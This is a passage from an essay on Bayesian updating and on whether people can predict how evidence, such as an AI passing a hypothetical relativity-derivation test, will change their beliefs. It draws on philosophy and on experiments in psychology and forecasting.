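The left side is the expected gain from looking at the evidence, and the right side is the expected gain from not looking. Looking can't do worse on average, because the person could always choose the same action whatever they found. The two sides are equal only if one action is best for every finding, in which case the evidence would not have changed the decision.

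This seems to show only that people should gather free evidence, whereas Ayer had asked about evidence they already have. Good replied that people can treat what they know as a record, and that consulting the record is itself a free observation. (He wasn't the first to see the main idea. Torsell finds a similar argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey left an unpublished proof.)

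Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* spells out the assumptions the proof needs. Getting the evidence must not take money or time, or mean giving up other opportunities. Looking must not affect anything the decision depends on. The person must choose the option with the highest expected value, update by Bayes' rule, and know in advance that they will do both. Searching billions of words for leaks isn't free, but the foundation should be willing to pay up to $3.4 million for a search that would settle the matter.

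Wheeler argues that the supposed exceptions to Good's result all involve a hidden cost of learning. Ahmed and Salow disagree, and their main counterexample is a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions. A glance tells a person where the hand is to within one step. If the hand is at 53, they can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those three are even, so the glance makes "even" more probable, although 53 is odd. If the hand is at an even position, the glance makes "odd" more probable. Someone who can pay 60 cents for a bet on "odd" or "even" that returns a dollar if it wins will therefore buy the losing bet every time they look first. If they didn't look, they would sensibly buy neither.

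The example assumes that people can have evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is, which is disputed. If they could tell, they would work out that the hand was in the middle of the three positions and bet correctly. This doesn't weaken the case for checking the training data, since a reader can tell whether an auditor has reported a leak. It matters more for someone who watches a system at work and relies on a vague sense that it understands physics.

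### When a plan carries over

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave an exact condition for following a plan in *Probability*. Let P stand for a person's credences before they learn a fact D, and Q for their credences afterwards. Following the plan means setting Q(H) equal to P(H | D). Jeffrey proves that this is equivalent to meeting two conditions together. One is that the person becomes certain of D, so that Q(D) = 1. The other, which he calls *rigidity*, is that learning D doesn't change what they think about H on the supposition that D is true:

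Q(H | D) = P(H | D)

A person can easily be certain of D and still break rigidity. In Jeffrey's example, a person reaches into a bag of jelly beans. They know that half the green ones are lime and half are mint, so they plan to give mint a credence of 1/2 if they draw a green one. They draw a green one, but they also see its shade, and they know that mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that shade. Their credence in mint should therefore be 2/3. If a reliable source had told them only that the bean was green, their credence should have stayed at 1/2.

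A telegram reading only "Passed" would justify 0.72 in the same way. Rigidity requires that the news not change the odds among the different ways of passing, which were 83 to 167 for a leak against no leak. Suppose the reader hears about the pass from a company whose records are so careless that a leak now seems as likely as not. The reader is still certain that the system passed, but their credence in H should be 0.5 × 0.916 + 0.5 × 0.325, or about 0.62.

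That calculation still uses the reader's earlier judgements. Rigidity has failed for "it passed", but it still holds for "it passed with a leak" and "it passed without one". The reader can therefore average the credences planned for those two cases, weighting each by how likely that case now seems. This is Jeffrey's rule for learning something without becoming certain of it. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proves that Good's result also holds for people who update this way. A plan stays usable for longer if it distinguishes the ways a system might pass.

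Even the way someone learns a fact can matter. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo, 2026) describes a case in which two people each toss a coin behind a curtain. If an onlooker sees a sign saying that at least one coin landed heads, the probability that both did is 1/3, since heads-heads is one of three equally likely possibilities. Suppose the onlooker instead sees the left-hand coin land heads before the curtain closes on the other, but doesn't know whose coin it is. They still learn that at least one person tossed heads, but the probability of two heads is now 1/2.

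The usual response is to count the way the news arrived as part of the evidence. Yablo grants that nothing is definitively wrong with this but prefers a new updating rule, partly because people may take in how the news arrived without being able to describe it. On either approach, someone who watches a system derive general relativity can be right to hold a different credence from someone who reads the headline, even if they had agreed on a plan.

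### Ramsey's remark

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Frank Ramsey recognized that planned and actual updates can differ. He explained a person's degree of belief in one claim given another by the odds at which they would now bet on the first, with the bet cancelled if the second is false. He warned that this may differ from how strongly they would believe the first claim once they were certain of the second, because learning the second "might for psychological reasons profoundly alter his whole system of beliefs".

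The 0.72 depends on many beliefs that a pass could change. A physicist who watches a machine derive general relativity may decide that the discovery took less genius than people thought, or may lose confidence in their own sense of what is difficult. Their estimates of 0.6 and 0.1 would then change along with their credence in H, and the 0.72 they calculated beforehand would no longer reflect what they think.

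Ramsey's remark explains why a person might fail to follow their plan, but it doesn't show that they are right to depart from it. His reasons are psychological, and they apply both to someone who panics and to someone who has understood something new. The same difference causes a problem for van Fraassen's Reflection principle. To defend the new credence, a person has to point to something they learned or worked out.

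### Possibilities nobody had listed

A person may learn that their list of explanations was too short. The reader has allowed for real ability, leaks and a small amount of luck. Suppose the system passes without a leak, but its records show that it generated millions of candidate equations and kept whichever fitted the orbit of Mercury, a method the reader had not considered. They now judge that another 63 of the 630 systems with neither the ability nor a leak could have passed in this way. This raises the number of passes without a leak from 167 to 230. Only 153 of those come from systems with the ability, so the credence after a pass without a leak should be 0.67, not 0.92.

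Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, gives a reason to expect that plans will leave something out. A plan that covered everything would need a language able to express every hypothesis science might ever need, and he doubts that such a language exists. He compares the probability calculus to a hand-held calculator, into which people enter only the hypotheses they care about for the current problem. If they left out something important, they have to enter it and start again.

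The reader could have reserved some credence for "something else", which would have been honest but wouldn't have given them a usable plan. To know how far a pass should move them, they would need to know how likely a pass was under "something else", and they can't estimate that without knowing what it is.

The freedom to depart from a plan is easy to abuse, since a clever critic can nearly always think of a new explanation for a success. Readers can guard against this by asking how probable they would have thought the explanation if someone had suggested it the day before the test, and by also looking for surprises that favour the machine. A shorter derivation than Einstein's, for example, would also have been missing from the plan and would probably have raised their credence.

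### Working out what a task requires

People can also have good reason to depart from a plan when they have learned no new fact about the world. Garber's argument starts from a problem that the philosopher Clark Glymour raised. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity on the grounds that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the oddity for more than half a century, so Einstein was already certain of it. Under Bayes' rule, a fact whose probability is already 1 can't raise confidence in a theory, yet Einstein's confidence rose, and surely it should have.

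Garber answers that Einstein learned his theory implied the known orbit. That implication is a truth of mathematics. Standard probability theory describes a reasoner who is already certain of every such truth and so can learn nothing from a calculation. Garber finds this an absurd standard for people. He says that not knowing the smallest prime above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds.

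He therefore treats "the theory implies the fact" as a separate claim that can have any credence from 0 to 1. He adds the rule that anyone who is certain of a premise, and certain that it implies a conclusion, must also be certain of the conclusion. He proves that a person can follow this rule and have consistent credences while still being uncertain about almost all such implications. When they finish a proof, they can update on the result as they would on any other discovery.

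Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that this approach has internal difficulties and can't solve Glymour's problem, which he thinks ordinary Bayesian theory can handle. Their dispute is about how to treat old evidence formally. A person assessing an AI test needs only the weaker claim that reasoning can properly change a credence, which is hard to deny.

Someone might realise only after an AI passes the relativity test that a library up to 1911 already contains Einstein's idea about gravity and acceleration, even though they knew the library's cutoff and the date of the idea beforehand. They might then raise the probability of a pass without the ability from 0.1 to 0.2. If they keep the probability of a pass with the ability at 0.6, the pass justifies a credence of 0.56 rather than 0.72. It would have been better to do this reasoning before the test, but the correction is still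 right. Many people went through something similar with chess, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who came to think that playing it well required less than he had supposed.

### "I will judge when I see it"

A person might refuse to make a plan because so many things can upset it, and say they will judge when they see what the machine does. An obvious objection is that this makes their view immune to evidence. W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian describe a more general version of this fault in *The Web of Belief*, their 1970s textbook on reasoning. They write that many fringe doctrines are so vague that nobody can tell what would refute them, and that believers take the lack of a refutation as a further reason to believe.

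A person who can't say in advance what would change their view may still change it readily when the time comes. The complaint confuses this with holding a view that no result would change. Jurors don't announce before a trial which exhibit would persuade them to convict, and we would think less of them if they did. But if a juror's verdict looks wrong, others can at least compare it with the evidence and the law. A person who says only "I will judge when I see it" gives others nothing to compare their judgement with, and may have trouble checking it themselves once they know the result.

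People who predict their own reaction to a test of AI intelligence also rely on their ability to recognise intelligence. *Updating Without Evidence* (Isaacs and Russell, 2022) describes someone waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person to come in is equally likely to be the friend or a stranger who looks similar. The person waiting always recognises the friend, but would also mistake the stranger for the friend half the time. They might plan to be certain whenever they recognise the friend, and to stay at 1/2 otherwise. But since they can't tell a true recognition from a false one, they will sometimes be certain and wrong. They do better if they plan to be 2/3 confident when it is the friend, because a third of the times they feel sure, they will be looking at the stranger. Someone who expects to recognise real understanding in an AI has the same problem, since a fluent imitation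 might impress them just as much.

Someone who declines to name a number should still say which considerations would matter to them and in which direction. For the relativity test, they could say that a pass would count for less if there had been a leak, a long run of hidden failures or a blind search through equations. They could add that it would count for more if the system explained why it had rejected other theories, or went on to solve new problems with the equations. They don't have to predict their final opinion, but if they later dismiss a pass that had every feature they said would count in its favour, they need to explain what they had left out.

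They can also set rough limits on their credence in H with Good's device of imaginary results, by imagining one result that wouldn't persuade them and another that would. With the numbers in the table, a pass without a leak has a likelihood ratio of about 25. Suppose someone accepts that ratio and expects to think H less likely than not after one such pass, but more likely than not after two independent ones. Their credence in H today must lie between about 0.0015 and 0.04.

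## Experiments on whether people predict their own change of mind

A planned update is only useful if people can imagine how they would react to a result they haven't seen, and Good's device relies on the same ability. Researchers have tested this ability by asking people what they would believe if they learned something, then checking what they believe after they learn it. People changed their minds much less than they had predicted in some experiments, and more, or sooner, in others.

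### Unwelcome facts

Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, surveyed 2,000 Americans about nine issues, including climate change, gun control, taxes on the top 1% and racism in the police. Each person answered on five of the issues and began each one by guessing a fact. For climate change, they guessed how many of the past 20 years were the hottest on record according to NASA. (The answer was 19.)

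For each issue, the researchers then randomly assigned people to three groups. A control group rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with a statement such as "climate change is occurring" or "government should take strong action against it". A second group learned the actual figure before answering. The third group said what they would think if that figure were true.

The third group predicted that the fact would change their views substantially: their imagined answers clearly differed from the control group's, in the direction the fact supported. But people who actually learned the fact gave much the same answers as the control group, with no statistically significant difference.

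Most of the gap came from facts that were awkward for a person's own side. Republicans had severely underestimated the NASA figure, and Democrats had severely overestimated the share of black people among those the police shot dead between 2015 and 2020, which the Washington Post put at 26.4%. Lilley and Wheaton see this as motivated reasoning, in which people accept welcome evidence and find fault with unwelcome evidence. Distrust of NASA or the newspaper can't easily explain the gap, because the third group imagined the same source reporting the same figure.

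The experiment doesn't show whether people's predictions or their reactions were mistaken. Lilley and Wheaton use people's own predictions as the standard for how far they should have moved, but people may have overstated how much the fact should matter. How much tax the top 1% already pay doesn't settle how much they ought to pay. The third group also considered three different figures, and people who answer the same question for each of three figures may feel that their answers ought to vary. That would exaggerate the predicted changes, though it wouldn't easily explain why unwelcome facts produced the larger gap.

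Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, found a related pattern when people were judging their own intelligence. Participants in a Bonn laboratory took an intelligence test and estimated their rank, from 1 for the top tenth of scores to 10 for the bottom tenth. A computer then picked one of two boxes and drew a ball from it. One box held balls numbered 1 to 10, and every ball in the other carried the person's true rank. Someone who drew a 2 would therefore have wanted it to come from the second box, since that would mean they ranked in the second-highest tenth.

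People who drew a 1, 2 or 3 rated the probability that the ball had come from the informative box about 10 percentage points higher than people who drew worse numbers did. A separate group, who only considered what they would think if they drew each number, showed no such bias. In both experiments, people's wishes affected their judgement mainly when the news was real, so someone who tries to predict their own bias by imagining the result may not feel that bias while imagining it.

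### Stating a reaction first

At the end of the survey, Lilley and Wheaton told the third group the true facts and asked for their actual opinions. Each issue had two questions, and these people had predicted their reaction to only one. On that question they largely kept to their prediction. On the other, the gap was almost as large as for people who had made no prediction.

The two questions in each pair were closely related. One pair was about whether the police are systemically racist and whether cities should move some police funding to social services. People who had predicted how a fact would affect their answer on racism mostly answered as they had predicted, but felt no pressure to apply the same fact to funding.

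A week later, the researchers asked everyone the questions again. The gap had widened again on the questions people had made predictions about, though it was still somewhat smaller than on the others. This remaining benefit was statistically significant under only one of the two ways they scored the answers. Lilley and Wheaton conclude that the method works only if people remember what they said. This suggests that the predictions made people want to look consistent rather than making them more open to evidence.

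The effect's narrowness matters for hypothetical tests of AI because people mean different things by "intelligent". Someone might say in advance that passing the relativity test would show human-level scientific ability, and accept that conclusion when a machine passes. They could still keep the same opinion about whether the machine understands physics, since they never said how a pass would affect it.

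### Imagined evidence with nothing at stake

Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, used a task unrelated to politics. They told 450 people in the United Kingdom how many blue and orange balls were in each of two bags, A and B. A computer picked a bag, with equal chances, and drew a ball from it. People then estimated the probability that the computer had picked bag A, and accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a £2 bonus. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer. If 70% of the balls in A and 30% of those in B are blue, a blue ball should raise the estimate for A from 0.50 to 0.70.

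One group of 150 saw the ball before making their estimate. A second group had to suppose the ball was a particular colour, and a third gave an estimate for each colour side by side. Everyone played ten rounds with different mixtures of balls.

People who saw the ball missed the correct answer by 7.2 percentage points on average. People who imagined one colour missed by 4 points more, an increase of over 50%, and those who considered both colours missed by 2.4 points more. The errors were mostly in the same direction, because people treated the evidence as weaker than it was. Economists describe this with an exponent, α. When the bags start out equally likely, the odds on A after a ball are

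odds = (likelihood ratio)^α

A person who follows Bayes' rule has an α of 1. Aina and colleagues estimated α at 0.76 for people who saw the ball and 0.63 for people who imagined one colour.

If the same exponents applied to a pass on the relativity test, which has a likelihood ratio of 6, a reader who only imagined the pass would treat that ratio as 6^0.63, or about 3.1, and would plan to move from 0.30 to 0.57. On seeing a real pass, they would treat it as 6^0.76, or about 3.9, and end at 0.63. Bayes' rule requires 0.72, so both updates are too small, and the planned one is further off. Carlsmith's GPT-6 example shows an error in the same direction, although he imagines a much larger gap.

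Imagining the evidence did more harm when the evidence was stronger, which is a problem for anyone who wants to name a decisive test. Imagining also made people less consistent. The researchers repeated some mixtures in disguise so they could compare a person's answers for both colours. In 14% of these comparisons, people who imagined one colour at a time broke the averaging rule by putting their credence in A above 0.50 for both colours or below 0.50 for both. People who saw the ball did this in 6% of comparisons.

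Considering both colours together helped when the bags were symmetric. If 85% of A is blue and 15% of B is, for example, a blue ball favours A exactly as strongly as an orange ball favours B. With bags like these, people who considered both colours were about as accurate as people who saw the ball. But if the shares are 95% and 30%, a blue ball favours A by about 3 to 1, while an orange ball favours B by 14 to 1. With lopsided bags like these, considering both colours did not help. Errors grew as the bags became more lopsided, and this growth was explained by some people treating lopsided bags as if they were symmetric.

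The relativity test is lopsided too, because a failure is weaker evidence than a pass. A reader who assumed the two were equally informative would lower their probability from 0.30 to 0.07 after a failure, when it should be 0.16. The tests people propose for AI are probably often like this, because people choose feats that even a capable system might not manage.

Before running the experiment, Aina and colleagues asked 38 academic economists to predict how accurate people who considered both colours in advance would be compared with people who saw the ball. Twenty-three expected no significant difference, and 14 expected thinking ahead to make people more accurate. Only one correctly predicted that it would make them less accurate. The researchers had chosen these economists for their knowledge of expectations and reasoning about hypothetical events, so the effect isn't obvious even to specialists.

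The researchers compared different people, so nobody in the experiment made a plan and then faced the result. The 70% to 30% mixture, which was closest to those in earlier experiments, showed no significant effect. People who imagined one colour also had less money at stake on each answer, because it counted only if that colour came up, although they took about as long to answer as people who saw the ball. The researchers suggest that such an abstract task may have made the possibilities harder to picture than in ordinary life.

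### Psychologists and replications

Scientists spend much of their careers on studies whose results they don't yet know, so they might be better than most people at predicting how they will change their minds. *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) analysed the answers of 1,096 psychologists. Each read summaries of up to three published findings that other researchers were about to test again with much larger samples. One finding was that Americans expect rich people to live further north in a city than poor people, while people in Hong Kong expect the reverse.

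The psychologists gave the probability that each effect was more than trivially small. McDiarmid then showed a randomly chosen group of them the plans for the new studies, along with six possible results for each, from an effect in the wrong direction to an enormous one. This group predicted what they would believe after seeing each result. Twelve to eighteen months later, all the psychologists learned the real results and gave new probabilities. McDiarmid didn't remind them of their earlier answers.

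He also calculated what Bayes' rule required. For each person, he combined their original estimate of the effect with the new result, giving more weight to whichever was more precise. The averages were as follows, as percentage probabilities that an effect was real:

| | Before | Predicted | After | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result should lower the probability | 63 | 31 | 28 | 5 |
| Result should raise the probability | 68 | 70 | 80 | 97 |

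McDiarmid had expected the psychologists to change their beliefs less than they predicted. Instead, they changed them slightly more than predicted after bad news for a finding, and about 10 points more after good news. The study later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists' Beliefs in New Study* (2021) describes the psychologists as good at predicting how their beliefs would change. That description is fair for bad news, but they had predicted almost no change after good news.

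They still fell well short of Bayes' rule. Part of the shortfall could be reasonable, because the calculation assumes that the new study was a fair test of the original finding, which a psychologist might doubt. McDiarmid looked separately at cases where people had given the new study the highest ratings for quality and for similarity to the original. In those cases people came closer, averaging 17 where Bayes' rule gave 4, and 83 where it gave 98. Doubts about quality seem to explain only some of the caution.

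He found that psychologists who had hoped a finding would hold up were only slightly more reluctant to abandon it than others who had started out equally confident. Those who rated themselves as experts on bias did no better than anyone else. People who scored higher on intellectual humility revised their beliefs a little further in the right direction.

These averages could match even if many individuals predicted their own reactions badly, some too high and others too low. Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 20 points. The psychologists might also have guessed that the study was about changing one's mind and tried to look open to evidence. But a wish to stick to their earlier answers probably doesn't explain the close match, because few people would remember after a year the numbers they had given for six imaginary results.

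### How much evidence people think they will want

Someone who proposes a test for AI often also predicts how much evidence would convince them. They might say that one solved problem wouldn't be enough, but ten might be. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (Klein and O'Brien, 2018) tested predictions of this kind in seven studies with more than 2,000 people.

In one experiment, people looked at paintings in an unfamiliar style and stopped when they knew whether they liked it. They needed 3.5 paintings on average. Other people, who had seen small copies of all 40 paintings and one at full size, predicted that they would need 16.3. People who tasted a new vegetable juice made up their minds after 1.5 small cups, while others predicted 3.6. Wanting to leave early isn't a good explanation for the gap, because deciding quickly didn't let anyone leave sooner. Surprise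 isn't a good explanation either, because people had sampled the paintings or juice before they made their predictions.

People also made up their minds sooner than they predicted when judging others. Participants read about a student's grades, a neighbour's behaviour or an athlete's results one at a time, in a series that was either all good or all bad. They predicted that they would need about five bad items to reach a bad verdict, but they needed three or four. They reached good verdicts earlier than predicted by a similar margin.

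Most of these studies compared different people, but one followed the same people. Participants received a cheerful email each day for five days, and after the first day they predicted when they would make up their minds about the service. On average they predicted day 3.4 and decided by day 3.0. The gap is much smaller than in the painting study, perhaps because they had only five days to choose from.

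Klein and O'Brien suggest that people decide on less evidence than they predicted because they make the prediction by thinking about how many examples would be enough in general, but then consider the actual evidence one example at a time, with a chance to decide at each one. If that is right, a sceptic who says they would need to see ten hard problems solved may be convinced by the fourth, and someone who promises to judge a chatbot on a month of use may dismiss it after two silly answers.

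These studies measured how soon people decide, not how much any one result changes their confidence. They also concerned matters of taste and low-stakes impressions, with very similar examples. AI performance varies much more from task to task, so a person might reasonably want a larger sample. Klein and O'Brien also expect people to gather more information when the stakes are high. It is unknown whether people would then predict needing more information, and still overestimate how much they would use.

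### Predicting other people's reactions

Many claims about future tests predict how other people will react. The El País columnist predicted what would happen to AI's detractors if a machine found general relativity. In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) studied predictions like this with about 600 Americans and twelve statements, some true and some false. One was that rhino horn is made of the same protein as hair and nails. Another was that the United States spent more than 10% of its 2023 federal budget on foreign aid.

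People gave their credence in a statement, received a clue that was right either 65% or 90% of the time, and gave a new credence. Other people then saw an earlier participant's starting credence and clue, and predicted that participant's new credence. They usually predicted the direction of the change correctly. But when two new credences should have differed by 10 points under Bayes' rule, the actual ones differed by about 6 points on average and the predicted ones by about 4.

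Agranov and Detkova describe this as underestimating how much others update, but their estimates point to a more specific mistake. Predictors gave the clue almost as much weight as the real participants had given it, but they gave the participants' starting credences only a little over half the weight, so their predictions were too close to 50%.

In another part of the experiment, people predicted the average final credence of a group without knowing which clues the group had received. Predictors who started with about the same credence as the group expected the average to stay roughly the same, as the averaging rule requires. Those who started with a different credence expected the group to move towards their own view. This is also consistent, because a person who is 80% sure that a statement is true should expect most clues to support it, and so should expect people who doubt it to become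 a little more confident in it.

However, predictors mostly ignored the quality of the clues. A source that is right 90% of the time should bring a group much closer to the predictor's view than one that is right 65% of the time, but predictors expected nearly the same effect from both. They expected a large difference only when they and the group started more than 40 points apart, and almost no difference on the three politically sensitive statements. An enthusiast who thinks no test will ever satisfy the sceptics may be making this mistake, by imagining how sceptics would react to evidence in general rather than to a particularly good test.

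Participants were also less certain than they said. Under Bayes' rule, a clue that might be wrong can't change a credence of exactly 0 or 1. But when participants who had claimed complete certainty received a clue against their view, their average confidence in it fell to 63%. So when someone says there is no chance that a machine is intelligent, it would be a mistake to treat that as a credence of exactly 0.

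### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things, so their results can't all go on one scale, but the direction of the error can be compared.

| | Subject | Compared with the prediction, people |
|---|---|---|
| Lilley and Wheaton | Political facts | changed their answers much less |
| Aina and colleagues | Balls from bags | responded more strongly |
| McDiarmid | Psychology findings | changed slightly more, or about 10 points more on good news |
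| Klein and O'Brien | Tastes and impressions | decided sooner |
| Agranov and Detkova | Other people's credences | ended further from 50% |

The political survey is the exception, because real facts moved its respondents less than imagined ones did. This resistance is more striking if imagining evidence normally makes it seem weaker, as it did in the bag experiments. The most likely reason for the exception is that the respondents had a stake in the facts, unlike people judging draws from a bag. They favored a side, and the shortfall was largest when a fact hurt that side. This explanation is a conjecture, since no single experiment varied the stakes while holding everything else fixed.

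Abstractness may affect the size of the errors, but it doesn't explain their direction. The psychologists were thinking about real studies with detailed plans, and on bad news they came within 3 points of their predictions. The political questions were just as concrete, but people's predictions were badly wrong.

There is little evidence that expertise explains the psychologists' success. Self-declared experts on bias did no better than their colleagues, and the economists misjudged how people would reason about bags. The psychologists may have done well because their question was well defined. They knew what the new study would measure and what form its result would take, and they were judging a claim about the size of that same effect. Lilley and Wheaton's respondents also received an exact number, but they had to decide for themselves what it implied about whether the police are racist.

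### Which of these is closest to judging AI

Some questions about AI resemble the psychologists' task. Suppose a person predicts what they would conclude about a model's programming skill if it completed 80% of a set of tasks that each take an engineer a day. The result is a number, the claim is about the ability the tasks measure, and the person can read the test's design beforehand. Predictions like this may be fairly good, though people may somewhat underestimate how much their view would change.

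Whether a machine that did this would be intelligent is more like the question about racism in the police. The fact is clear, but people have to decide for themselves what it implies, and they can change that decision afterwards without noticing. They may also prefer one answer. A critic who has published many articles has a reputation to protect, as did the political experts whose failed forecasts the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied. An investor in AI may want to hear that a machine translates well, and a translator may not.

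People could mispredict their reactions to the same test result in opposite directions. Someone who has taken no public position and finds the subject a bit unreal will probably react more strongly to a pass than they expect, while someone who has spent years arguing that machines can't think will probably react less strongly. Both could be sincere in their predictions, because people don't accurately imagine how strongly a real result will affect them or how much they will want to explain it away.

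Judging AI adds a difficulty that these experiments didn't include, because people have little experience of what an AI's success on one task implies about its success on others. In the experiments, the bags of balls came with stated proportions, and the psychologists knew roughly what a replication can show. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) points out that an AI may pass a business school exam that most people would find hard, yet fail a spelling test that almost anyone would pass. The features that make a task hard for people don't reliably make it hard for a machine. Someone who assumes that an AI that passes a test can do whatever a person who passed it could do may therefore plan the wrong update, even if they predict their own reaction perfectly.

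No one appears to have published a direct test of self-prediction about AI, in which people say what they would conclude if a machine did something and then what they conclude once it has. *Human Learning about AI* studies how people revise their views after seeing an AI's results, but not what they had predicted they would believe. Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, instead examines whether people who disagree about the risks can change each other's minds by working together.

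McDiarmid's design would suit such a test well. Before a new model's release, researchers could ask people what they would think of its abilities if it reached each of several scores. After the release, they could ask the same questions and a few closely related ones. A comparison group would make no predictions, to show whether predicting had changed the reaction. The researchers would also need to record what else people had learned in the meantime, because news such as a leak in the training data could justify a different reaction from the one they predicted.

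## What experts do when their forecasts fail

Political experts have already faced something close to McDiarmid's test. Philip Tetlock spent nearly twenty years asking them for forecasts, then went back to them after events had proved them right or wrong. He describes the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2017), a new edition of his 2005 book. His 284 experts worked as commentators or advisers on politics and economics, and by 2003 they had given him 82,361 forecasts, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007).

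Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* is famous for showing that experts forecast barely better than someone who gives each of three possible outcomes the same chance. Tetlock also had experts commit in advance to how much a result would count against their views, and most of them later changed their minds by less than that.

### Reputational bets

Tetlock asked experts how likely their own view of a situation was to be right, how likely an event was if that view was right, and how likely the event was if the main rival view was right instead. These answers give a prior and a likelihood ratio, so Bayes' rule determines how confident the expert should be in their view once the result is known. Tetlock called this a *reputational bet*, because the expert stakes some of a theory's reputation on whether the event happens.

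Tetlock asked his experts whether Quebec would leave Canada. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert is 80% sure that Canada's divisions are too deep for the country to last. The expert thinks Quebec has an 80% chance of voting for independence if this view is right and a 20% chance if the rival view is right. In 1995 Quebec voted to stay, which had a 20% chance on the expert's view and an 80% chance on the rival view. The odds in favor of the expert's view should therefore fall from 4:1 to 1:1, and the expert's confidence in it from 80% to 50%.

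Tetlock divided his experts into "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. He took the names from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. When events surprised them, foxes moved 59% of the distance that Bayes' rule required and hedgehogs moved 19%. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, and LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, both give these figures. If they applied to the expert on Canada, and a second surprise of the same strength followed, the credences would be:

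| | At first | After one surprise | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Fox | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Hedgehog | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

These are averages, and some hedgehogs did worse, becoming more confident in a view after it had failed.

When their forecasts came true, hedgehogs moved their credences 80% of the required distance, and foxes moved theirs 60%. Hedgehogs moved less after failures, so they can become more confident even when the evidence is balanced. Suppose the expert on Canada gets one forecast right and the next one wrong, with equally strong evidence each time. The expert's credence should return to 0.80, where it began, but a hedgehog's would end at 0.88. A hedgehog who kept updating this way could be wrong half the time and still grow steadily more certain.

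Many experts had also made a mistake before any result came in. An expert who is 80% sure of one view should still allow for the other. In the Quebec example, the overall probability of a vote to leave should be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Tetlock found that experts nearly always gave the figure that followed from their own view alone, here 0.80.

It is less clear that the experts ended up with the wrong beliefs. Tetlock used their own answers to calculate how much they should have changed their minds, and those answers may have overstated how much the event would show. If the expert on Canada had given probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, a vote to stay would have required a fall only to 0.73, which is almost exactly where the hedgehog ends up. So the mistake may have been making too bold a forecast rather than being stubborn afterwards. LeCompte's summary gives some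 support to this reading, since hedgehogs made the bolder predictions and were wrong more often than right when they were boldest.

Later research fits the figure for foxes surprisingly well. After bad news about a finding, the average belief of the psychologists in McDiarmid's study moved 60% of the required distance. After good news it moved only about 40%. They didn't share the hedgehogs' preference for success, perhaps because most of them were judging other people's work. In 2020 Pavel Atanasov, Tetlock and others reported on a large forecasting tournament in which people could revise their estimates as often as they liked. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions.

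### In defence of the hedgehogs

The economist Bryan Caplan complained that Tetlock asked only hard questions, and that experts would have looked better if he had included some easy ones. Collins thinks this is fair. The complaint affects the comparison with guessing, but not the finding about how far experts changed their views.

Tschoegl and Armstrong make a more interesting defence. Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a bank, and noticed that his clients, who managed investment funds, never relied on one forecaster because they wanted to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. A pessimistic hedgehog and an optimistic one gave them the two ends of that range, and a hedgehog who drifted towards the middle after each failure would have been useless to them. The hedgehogs also had to believe their own forecasts, because clients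 ignored forecasters who only pretended to hold an unusual view.

In support of this, Collins reports that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because hedgehogs made extreme errors in opposite directions. So a public argument about AI might benefit from a few people who never change their minds. That doesn't make any one of them a good guide to what is true, or give them a reason to believe what they say. A forecaster could argue for an extreme view in public and hold a more moderate one in private, although Tschoegl's clients would apparently have noticed the difference.

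Foxes overestimate probabilities more than other experts do when they consider many detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts to split the question about Quebec into scenarios with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions, and to give a probability for each. Probabilities that cover every possibility should add up to 1, but the experts' added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' to 2.09. When the foxes then cut their numbers back to a total of 1, they didn't return to their original forecasts, and they were no longer more accurate than the hedgehogs. Similarly, a reader who imagines a dozen detailed ways for an AI to pass the relativity test could come to expect a pass just from having imagined them.

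### Seven defences

Experts who had been wrong gave reasons for not changing their minds, which Tetlock sorted into seven types. An expert could argue that the test was flawed, that an outside shock had intervened, that the forecast had almost come true, that it was wrong only on timing, that politics is hopelessly unpredictable, that it was the right mistake to make, or that the result was bad luck. Hedgehogs relied on these arguments more than foxes did, though any of the seven can be a good one.

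Gershman (2019) gives the classic example of a successful defence. Astronomers found that Uranus was not following the path Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune. The same defence failed for Mercury's orbit, where Newton's theory was at fault.

Whether a failure should count more against a theory or against a background assumption depends on how sure the forecaster was of each. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of a theory and 60% sure that nothing outside it will interfere. If both are true, the forecast can't fail. Otherwise it fails half the time. After a failure, Bayes' rule lowers the credence in the theory from 0.90 to 0.78, and the credence that nothing interfered from 0.60 to 0.13, so the forecaster is right to blame an outside shock. But if the forecaster had been 95% sure that nothing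 would interfere, the same failure would lower the credence in the theory to 0.31. Blaming a shock is therefore reasonable only to the extent that the forecaster thought beforehand that one might occur. If a forecaster said "90%" without mentioning shocks, the other 10% already had to cover all of them, including assassinations, market crashes and wars.

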